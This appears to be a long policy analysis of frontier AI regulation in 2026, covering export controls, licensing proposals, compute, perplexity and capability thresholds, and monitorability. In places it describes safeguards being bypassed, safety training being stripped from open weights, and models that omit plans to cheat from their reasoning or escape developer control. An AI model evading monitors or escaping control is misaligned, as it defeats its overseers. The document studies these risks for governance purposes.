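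An American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and reach their full hacking ability, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The National Law Review reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had brought the controls on itself by its "recklessness" in responding (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Outsiders could not settle the dispute without knowing how serious the weakness was.

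On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again but kept the restriction on Fable 5. For a few days, selected organisations could use Mythos 5 while the public could not use Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. This makes some sense if officials were approving the users as much as the model.

OpenAI restricted its own new model, GPT-5.6, on the same day. It said it had shown the government what the model could do and, at the government's request, was releasing it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step towards wider release. Officials had only made a request, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best models for two weeks.

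According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day. Fable 5 had been unavailable to the public for 19 days. It returned with new guardrails and passed more requests to weaker models, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

The letter of 12 June relied on two provisions of export law, not on the executive order. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the Commerce Department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

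Mayer Brown finds both uses novel. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that power. Nobody had previously applied the military-intelligence provision to every foreign person in the world. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

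### A licence without published criteria

When the order was signed, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued that the voluntary programme was really an involuntary licensing regime. His later essay *What Should Be Done*, on his blog Hyperdimensional, cites Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof that he was right. The essay carries a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views.

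His main complaint is that no developer could find out how to qualify, because the administration didn't know either. Officials were reportedly working on a standard, but it might be classified, and AI was moving so fast that it might be out of date within months. He also doubts the government had the people to write a good one. It had hired someone with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic to run its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then fired him within days. The centre's remaining staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of the crisis.

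Delay is unusually expensive for AI developers because, as Ball explains, they recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. Developers also need ordinary users to show them where safeguards are too loose or too strict, which they can't learn from a hundred approved companies.

Ball worries most about who those companies are. If officials choose who gets the best models, they will probably choose organisations that are already powerful, starting with the government itself, and the public won't see what those organisations do with the models. Ball fears that licensing will reduce the number of people who can use frontier models, whereas Guha and colleagues fear that it will reduce the number of companies that can build them.

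Ball still thinks the government was right to worry about catastrophic risk. He expected officials to refuse every broad release until they had a standard, which was too pessimistic, since they let Fable 5 return within days. But his complaint about the lack of criteria still holds. As the Cato Institute put it, no one knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The next developer could therefore learn little from either the refusal or the approval.

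In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, the government used the veto without the required testing. The episode is therefore strong evidence against improvised licensing and much weaker evidence against the kind the FDA practises. It also shows that officials will use a veto when they are frightened enough, whether or not Congress has designed one. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that even if the decision was right, the government should not have had to rely on legally doubtful powers made for other purposes, with no due process for the company. He also warns that an agency can't build the necessary expertise in days or even months, so Congress should start before the next emergency.

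### The AEGIS draft

Anthropic proposed putting a judge in charge. On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that the company had been showing members of Congress a draft bill, known as AEGIS, that would require large developers to test their models, publish the findings and have outside evaluators review them. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, an evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind named in the bill would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

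Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and exceed SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other department or official could suspend a model.

This is narrower than Amodei's recommendation in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government be able to block or reverse the release of a model that didn't meet high safety standards. His list of dangers also included automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The draft also reverses the burden of proof, because a model stays on sale unless Commerce can convince a judge that it is dangerous.

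| | Drug approval | June 2026 export letter | AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The FDA | The Commerce Department | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| Who has to prove what | The company, that the drug is safe and works | Nobody outside government knew | Commerce, that there is an imminent risk above the threshold |
| Until someone decides | No sales | No foreign access, and in practice no access at all | The model stays available |

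Under AEGIS, Commerce would probably lose a case against the hypothetical model. Commerce could show that the model completed 3 of 10 simulated attacks without its safeguards, but the developer would point to 300 attempts that failed with the safeguards on. An FDA-style authority could refuse the same model on the same evidence, because the developer hasn't shown what happens if an attacker gets past the safeguards.

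Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government couldn't use the bill against a model likely to kill only a few people, or against AI-powered fraud. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Ball's co-author on regulating large developers, called the bill "astonishingly bad". Bullock found it "pretty reasonable", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that relies on licensed private verifiers. He thought the bill's weaker shutdown power might make sense to anyone who didn't trust the president to use a stronger one fairly. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) collects these reactions and accuses Anthropic of putting its business interests ahead of safety.

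Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement reproduced on thezvi. He said the company had taken the thresholds from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He wanted courts to be able to act quickly, as they can over urgent workplace dangers. He thought the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He also noted that the draft would let a court halt a model's internal use, and that developers would have to report a model that escaped containment and got into outside systems. The Hugging Face attack fits that description, although it would probably not have justified a halt.

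Anthropic had reason to fear abuse because, besides the June suspension, the administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February. Mowshowitz answers that some AI disasters can't be undone, so the government must be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. Both concerns are reasonable, and a bill could partly address both by allowing an immediate halt that lapses after a few days unless a judge extends it.

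The draft may not even protect Anthropic from another export letter like June's. Cimino said it would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place. If so, an official who didn't expect to convince a judge could send a letter instead, and requiring a court's approval would do less to guard against favouritism.

### What an applicant would have to prove

None of this specifies how safe a model has to be. "Imminent" and "foreseeable" don't give a probability of harm, and "high standards of safety" has yet to be defined. American drug law requires "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug works, and reviewers have spent decades working out what that means for different diseases. An AI licence needs an equivalent standard, so that developers know what they must show as well as whom to ask for approval.

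A fixed test could supply one. The authority might refuse any model that completes more than 1 of 10 simulated attacks, and the hypothetical developer would know before applying that its model would fail. But good safeguards would then have no effect on the decision, and developers could train their models to do badly on that test. If the authority asked for a safety case instead, the developer could rely on its safeguards, but it would have to find evidence for the missing claims. The authority would also need capable reviewers, and Ball found few of them in the government in June.

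On the spectrum that Schuett and colleagues describe, a firm's licence could rest on fixed rules for security and shutdown, while approval of a release could depend on a safety case. The authority could also follow the FDA's practice of agreeing on the endpoint before the trial. The authority and the developer would decide in advance how skilled the attackers must be, how long they get, and what result would support the claim about safeguards. In the hypothetical developer's case, they would have had that discussion before the 300 attempts, when the authority could still have asked for more skilled attackers.

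## Thresholds on training compute and other proxies

Legislators must first decide which developers an authority may ask for proof. Because the proof is meant to establish which models are dangerous, legislators choose developers using a proxy that is easy to measure and correlates with danger. The usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Other candidates are perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and the developer's spending.

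### Counting the operations

A dense model uses all its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, for every token, a word or fragment of a word. For such a model, a good estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes for each parameter and each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more. The invented model could be a dense model with 300 billion parameters and 22 trillion training tokens, since 6 × (3×10^11) × (2.2×10^13) is about 4×10^25.

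Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network, so the formula needs the number of active parameters. *MAI-1*, a page of technical notes on Microsoft's models, reports that MAI-Base-1 has a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active, and was pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives 6.3×10^24 FLOP, which is below both the European and the Californian threshold. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give 1.8×10^26 FLOP, which is above both.

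Outsiders often don't know how many tokens a developer used, but they can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time, then adjusting for the time the chips spend waiting. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft pre-trained a newer model, MAI-Base-2, on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days. Each chip can perform roughly 2.5×10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. If the chips averaged 40% of that, the run took about 5×10^25 FLOP.

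The first formula casts doubt on this estimate. MAI-Base-2 has 80 billion active parameters, so Microsoft would have needed about 110 trillion tokens to use that much compute, more than three times as many as for MAI-Base-1. The chips may well have averaged much less than 40%, but the run would fall below 10^25 only if they averaged under 8%. An outsider can therefore place this model above the European threshold with some confidence, even though the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

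### Thresholds in law and in proposals

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, New York, Illinois and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in Congress, use the same figure as California. Anthropic (2026) recommends 10^25 FLOP in its Advanced AI Framework, together with a test of the developer's size.

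| Law or proposal | Compute | Money | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | No test | Covered |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Covered |
| California and New York | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heavier duties only | Not covered |
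| Great American AI Act (draft) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million in yearly revenue | Not covered |

The invented model would need two and a half times as much compute to exceed California's threshold. Its developer's $2 billion in revenue makes no difference there, because the revenue test applies only to developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold.

Neither number marks a level of compute known to be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models above 10^26 FLOP particularly likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill that used this figure, meant the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

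### The case for compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the best case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They first argue that a developer knows roughly how much compute a large training run will use before there is a model to test, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. An authority can then ask about safeguards before training ends. The EU's AI Act relies on this by requiring developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

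Large training runs are also hard to hide because they need thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and often a cloud company that bills for the compute. A developer could stay under the threshold by using less compute, but the same methods would then produce a weaker model.

The threshold also exempts firms that can't afford such a run. If a chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second and costs $3 an hour to rent, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $83 million, far more than most start-ups and universities can afford. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $8 million, which a well-funded start-up could pay. As chips get cheaper, a low compute threshold exempts fewer small firms, so exempting them depends more on a financial test like Anthropic's.

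Heim and Koessler propose using a compute threshold only as a first filter, and don't treat the size of a training run as proof that a model is dangerous or safe. Under this proposal, catching a harmless model does little harm, since the developer only has to run some tests. It is more serious to miss a dangerous model, because that model may then get no scrutiny at all.

### Smaller models with the abilities of larger ones

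Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that such misses will be common, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Many small models outperform larger ones from a few years earlier. Scaling laws are formulas that estimate how much better a larger model will be at predicting text, but they are much worse at predicting which abilities it will have.

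Better training methods explain part of the change. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by around 400% a year. Even if that means only a fourfold gain, a developer could match this year's 10^26 FLOP model with 2.5×10^25 FLOP next year and about 6×10^24 the year after, which would also be below the European threshold. Efficiency also differs between developers at any given time. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports Microsoft's claim that its new model used pre-training compute 4 to 12 times more efficiently than DeepSeek's V4 Pro Base.

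Microsoft's earlier model, MAI-Thinking-1, may already fall below every compute threshold in the table, even though Microsoft AI (2026) describes it as competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of benchmarks. Microsoft built it on MAI-Base-1, and the total training compute would reach 10^25 FLOP only if later training added almost 60% to the compute used in pre-training. The comparison with Sonnet 4.6 is the company's own, and a good benchmark score doesn't make a model dangerous.

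A developer can also get a strong small model through distillation, which means training it on a larger model's answers. DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with about 800,000 examples, mostly from its R1 model. It reported that one of the resulting models, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. A threshold that counts only the compute used to train the small model would miss the compute that went into the larger one.

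A developer can also make a model more capable after training by letting it compute for longer when answering. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, works through a problem before answering and usually does better with more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the smaller o1-mini was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, yet could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics.

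A regulator can't correct for this with a fixed allowance, because estimates of the effect vary so widely. Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 that most of the improvements they surveyed, such as better prompting and access to tools, helped as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some as much as increasing it more than twentyfold. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, claimed in 2024 that the reasoning approach was like a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. The two figures concern different techniques, and Brown was describing his own company's work.

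Supporters can reply that the largest developers also use better methods and combine them with the largest computers, so a new danger should usually appear first in a model above the threshold, even if smaller models catch up later. This is a good argument for using compute as an early warning, but new dangers won't necessarily appear in that order. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the older and weaker GPT-4.5.

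### What counts as training

A compute threshold also needs a definition of training. When governments first adopted these thresholds, pre-training accounted for about 99% of a model's training compute, so the definition hardly mattered. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by 2025 observers thought later stages such as reinforcement learning took 10 to 20%, and many expected that share to rise.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list further questions that a legislature would have to answer, including whether to count the compute developers use to generate artificial training data with models. Suppose the invented developer had used 7×10^25 FLOP to generate such data. The law would apply to its model only if California counted that compute, which would bring the total to 1.1×10^26 FLOP.

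Training runs also fail and restart from a saved copy, so some steps happen twice. A model may one day keep learning while customers use it, in which case its training never ends. If a developer uses a covered model to find a much more efficient design, then uses that design to train a second model below the threshold, it is unclear whether the second model should also be covered.

A legislature could answer all of these questions, but different states might answer them differently, so one model could be covered in New York and exempt in Illinois. Developers near a threshold would have a reason to choose the accounting method that keeps them below it. Regulators would then have to spend time checking developers' calculations instead of examining the model.

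### Coverage by firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid these disputes by regulating the developer instead of the model. Their sample wording applies to any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Regulation could then cover the company's small models too.

They compare AI companies with banks. A drug company can't normally make a pill riskier after shipping it, but a failure inside a bank can turn a safe financial product into a dangerous one overnight. The safety of a widely used AI model likewise depends on what its developer does every day to secure and monitor it. Some dangers, such as a spy stealing a powerful training method or an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems, don't come from any particular model.

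A law that covers firms also does not need to define what counts as a new model. That is hard to define because, as Ball notes, developers make small updates to their models almost weekly. Under a firm-based law, a developer could report at regular intervals on any new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. It could also report when it made a decision likely to raise the risk substantially, whether or not it called the result a new model.

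A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal works less well for dangerous models from companies that spend less. At the rental price assumed above, the final training run for the invented model cost about $33 million, a thirtieth of their spending trigger, so its developer would be covered only if salaries, experiments and other models brought the total above $1 billion. If models well behind the frontier became able to help terrorists make biological weapons, a firm-based law would miss many of the companies that make them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They suggest strengthening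 critical infrastructure against misuse, and possibly a separate regime if only a manageable number of firms are involved.

Spending is also a proxy, and better algorithms weaken it for the same reason they weaken compute. Its practical advantage is that an auditor can check a company's accounts without deciding how to count a restarted training run. A legislature could also use both proxies. Anthropic's framework covers only developers that meet both a compute test and a money test, which spares small firms but misses developers that meet only one test. A law that covered any developer meeting either test would leave fewer gaps but burden more companies.

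### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In the OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a proxy based on how much a model has learned. The proxy, log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each actual next token in text it hasn't seen in training, so a lower number means better predictions. OpenAI measures it on text from its own codebase, before reinforcement learning and other later training.

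The middle column below shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model with each score gives to the correct next token. It assumes the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could converse fluently |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
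| About 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, which he can't yet name |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, for instance with a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. A week later, OpenAI adopted much the same position. It calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and wants to use it alongside other evaluations.

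Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms. Two models that reach 0.76 are rated the same, even if one used a tenth of the other's compute. Developers can also measure perplexity repeatedly during pre-training, without having to guess which prompts will reveal a hidden ability.

The published scores suggest that a limit would soon matter. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity across 13 OpenAI models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one, though the new rate is based on only a few months of releases. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent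 to automation.

### What perplexity leaves out

Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't capture progress outside pre-training, especially the gains from step-by-step reasoning. This is a large omission. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on thezvi, that the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though the models were almost three years apart. OpenAI introduced its reasoning models in between, so a perplexity limit would have missed the same advance that exposed the weakness of compute thresholds.

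Pachocki also admits that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. He says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Mowshowitz doubts that the lower score necessarily caused the jump in mathematics, since almost everything about these models improves over time. A limit at 0.70 would have the same weakness as one at 10^26 FLOP, because no one has connected either number to a particular danger.

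*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) adds that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Perplexity penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a model that becomes slightly more accurate and much more confident can score worse than its predecessor.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. It can't fall to zero, because some of the next tokens in any text are unpredictable. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so regulators couldn't assume that equal drops in perplexity carry equal risk.

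### Comparing scores between developers

Developers divide text into tokens differently, which changes log-perplexity even when their models predict equally well. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80 nats per token, while another splits it into 200 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 1.00. Both total 200 nats, so the models predicted the file equally well. The second model's average is higher only because the same total is divided by fewer tokens. Dividing the total by the file's length in bytes removes this distortion. Engineers usually express the result in bits per byte, which is about 0.29 for both models.

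Microsoft has published one score that is directly comparable with OpenAI's, because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and OpenAI let it use the test set. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in a statement quoted on thezvi that MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He called the access to the test set a special case and said that other comparisons might need bits per byte and different test sets.

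Even OpenAI's own scores may not be fully comparable with each other. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the company changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected the earlier figures. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the sudden acceleration is an artefact of the measurement, though he doubts that it is.

A binding limit would give developers close to it a reason to want a worse score. A developer could, for example, train its model on less code and more biology. The model would then do badly on a test made from OpenAI's codebase while learning more about dangerous pathogens. A fair test would need text that no developer had seen, drawn from many fields, and an outsider would have to run it on the base model, which developers guard closely.

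None of this is in place yet. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, says the proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Anthropic had not published comparable scores when Mowshowitz wrote. He thought securities law might make that difficult before 14 December, when the quiet period after the company's stock-market listing was due to end.

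## Capability thresholds and limits on risk

With a capability threshold, the developer decides in advance what to do if a model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a network, and tests for that ability directly. Training compute and perplexity give a regulator only indirect evidence of what a model can do. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, rank evaluations of dangerous capabilities above training compute and general benchmarks as a guide to how powerful a model is, though these evaluations are also the most expensive of the three.

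A risk threshold limits the probability of the harm. That is closer to what the public cares about, but nobody can measure it directly.

### From a threat to a decision

A developer sets a capability threshold by starting with a harm and working towards a test. The invented developer could have reached its framework's if-then rule like this.

1. Describe the harm. A criminal group uses the model to break into an electricity grid and causes more than $1 billion in damage.
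2. Name the ability the group needs. It can already buy stolen passwords, but it has nobody who can get from an office computer to the machines that control the grid.
3. Choose a test. Testers put the model in a simulated network and count how often it reaches the controls.
4. Set the score. The developer decides that more than 2 successes in 10 runs would be worrying.
5. Fix the response. Above that score, the company will release the model only if fewer than 1 in 100 misuse attempts get past its safeguards.

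An error in an early step carries through to the later ones. If criminal groups already have people with the skill being tested, the model adds little and the company has restricted it unnecessarily. The score understates the risk if these groups can keep retrying. A model that succeeds in 1 run out of 20 is below the threshold, but someone who runs it 1,000 times can expect about 50 successes.

The largest developers mostly leave out the fourth step. OpenAI and Anthropic describe a dangerous ability in words and let their staff judge from several tests whether a model has it. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it can't yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Not setting a passing score in advance avoids tying a big decision to a test that may soon be too easy. But it also means the company decides how to interpret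 the results after seeing them, when it already knows which answer would be convenient.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before the company releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, the safeguards must also be in place during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

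A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day. On that basis, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent, including in training and tests. Help Net Security reports that such monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

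OpenAI then looked for firmer evidence, which it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. Since the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that V8's maintainers didn't know about. In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and turned an ordinary user's access to a well-defended operating system into full control. On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model.

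OpenAI's staff applied this label using judgment rather than a score. The definition requires success against "many" systems, but the expert assessments that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system, so staff had to judge how far the results would apply to other targets. They were cautious, but a company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that two targets are not many.

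OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the finding, having decided that its safeguards were good enough. Because of the finding, it withheld the model's most advanced hacking abilities from ordinary customers. A small group of testers got them first, and a programme for people who defend computer systems was to follow. In a test of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Since Astra doesn't refuse every such request, OpenAI also relies on separate filters and monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some that have nothing to do with cybersecurity.

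The delay caused by the threshold is harder to estimate. OpenAI's two-week pause in training followed both the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra, and the attack alone might have been enough to prompt it. The restrictions of 7 August and the limited access at release are the clearest effects of the threshold.

### Claude Opus 5.5 between two thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

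Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic bases this largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 performed much like that model and still had several of the weaknesses that had persuaded Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace a scarce expert. The newer finding is therefore no stronger than the older one. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that the older finding depended on evaluations that take a lot of human work. Such tests may be more realistic than automatic ones, but a company can't easily repeat them for every new model.

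The finding for Opus 5.5 matched what Anthropic had said about Opus 5 in July, so the model's category didn't change, but the safeguards did. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet*, Opus 5 had launched with fairly relaxed restrictions, while Opus 5.5 got the protections of Fable 5.1 because its abilities in biology and cybersecurity were comparable to those of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was evidently making finer distinctions than its two thresholds do. Researchers with a legitimate need for the blocked abilities can apply for access.

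A CB-2 finding might have changed less than its name suggests. Anthropic plans to respond by extending the CB-1 protections to more kinds of use, identifying the most worrying threats, and advising policymakers on them. The expanded biological safeguards on Opus 5.5 may already cover part of this response. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or cause a catastrophe with a stolen model, but it says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

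Anthropic has also changed the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to cover models that could help "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The version of 26 May 2026 covers only models that could substitute for a world-leading specialist, which Anthropic calls a clarification. In June the company judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, although it thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, a description that seems much closer to the old wording than to the new one.

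### The case for agreeing on the response beforehand

Capability thresholds are attractive because they depend on what a model can do, regardless of what it cost to train. They apply to a small model with a dangerous ability but not to a huge model without one. Testing against a threshold also shows which ability is dangerous, so the developer can restrict the model's use for hacking without also restricting its use for chemistry.

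It matters to decide on the response early because the decision gets harder later. Once a flagship model is finished, every week of delay costs money, and the people who want to wait must argue with colleagues who have spent months building it. If there is a written rule, they can cite it. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before its models approached these abilities. In August 2026, it imposed new restrictions within about a day of a worrying result, which is probably the best evidence so far that the method can work as intended.

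But a company can change the rules it sets for itself. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025, OpenAI decided that it could release "high risk" models after taking steps to reduce the danger, and that it would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause under competitive pressure.

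A company can also adjust safeguards without any new finding about a model's abilities. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85% because the filters had been stopping too much harmless work. Anthropic still barred virology and toxicology. The change may well have been sensible, but an outsider who knew only that the model was at CB-1 couldn't have predicted it.

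Most of these responses also assume that the developer keeps control of the model. Toh and Jain cite researchers who spent less than $200 on computing power to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose weights Meta had published. If a developer intends to publish the weights, filters and refusals offer little protection, so the developer would have to keep the dangerous ability out of the model.

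### Proposals to stop at a threshold until safeguards are shown

In an OpenAI essay of 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose turning individual companies' thresholds into a common barrier that developers could pass only by showing sufficient safeguards. The barrier would apply to progress in capabilities, so a developer couldn't avoid it by keeping a model in-house.

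Altman and Brockman would make the first barrier depend on monitorability. OpenAI defines this as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. OpenAI chose this property because its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. It also wants to limit how far AI may surpass people, even if the AI is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand.

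According to NDTV Profit, Amodei has similarly suggested requiring evidence of specific safety properties before a developer can advance or deploy a model that has reached a defined capability threshold. He thinks such a checkpoint would be harder for developers to get around than limits on training computers or on the use of AI in AI research. He also made pacing the frontier one of five principles for legislation in his November essay.

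OpenAI complains that pausing work in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other developers had comparable standards. A shared restriction, such as a common waiting period, would ease the pressure not to pause.

Neither OpenAI's proposal nor Pachocki's essay on perplexity sets a first limit or a test of monitorability. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will take judgement, but doesn't say who would make those judgements. It also doesn't say what would happen to a developer that refused to stop, or to one in a country that hadn't agreed to the standards.

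Judging whether a model's risk is acceptable takes more than a measure of monitorability. Suppose monitors catch 95% of forbidden actions, the model attempts one such action in every 100,000 tasks, and customers give it a million tasks a day. The model would make 10 attempts a day, and the monitors would miss one every two days on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often a missed attempt causes harm and how severe the harm is.

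### How older industries arrive at a number

American aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours came from accident records. Airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 kinds of failure that could bring it down, and divided the allowance equally among them.

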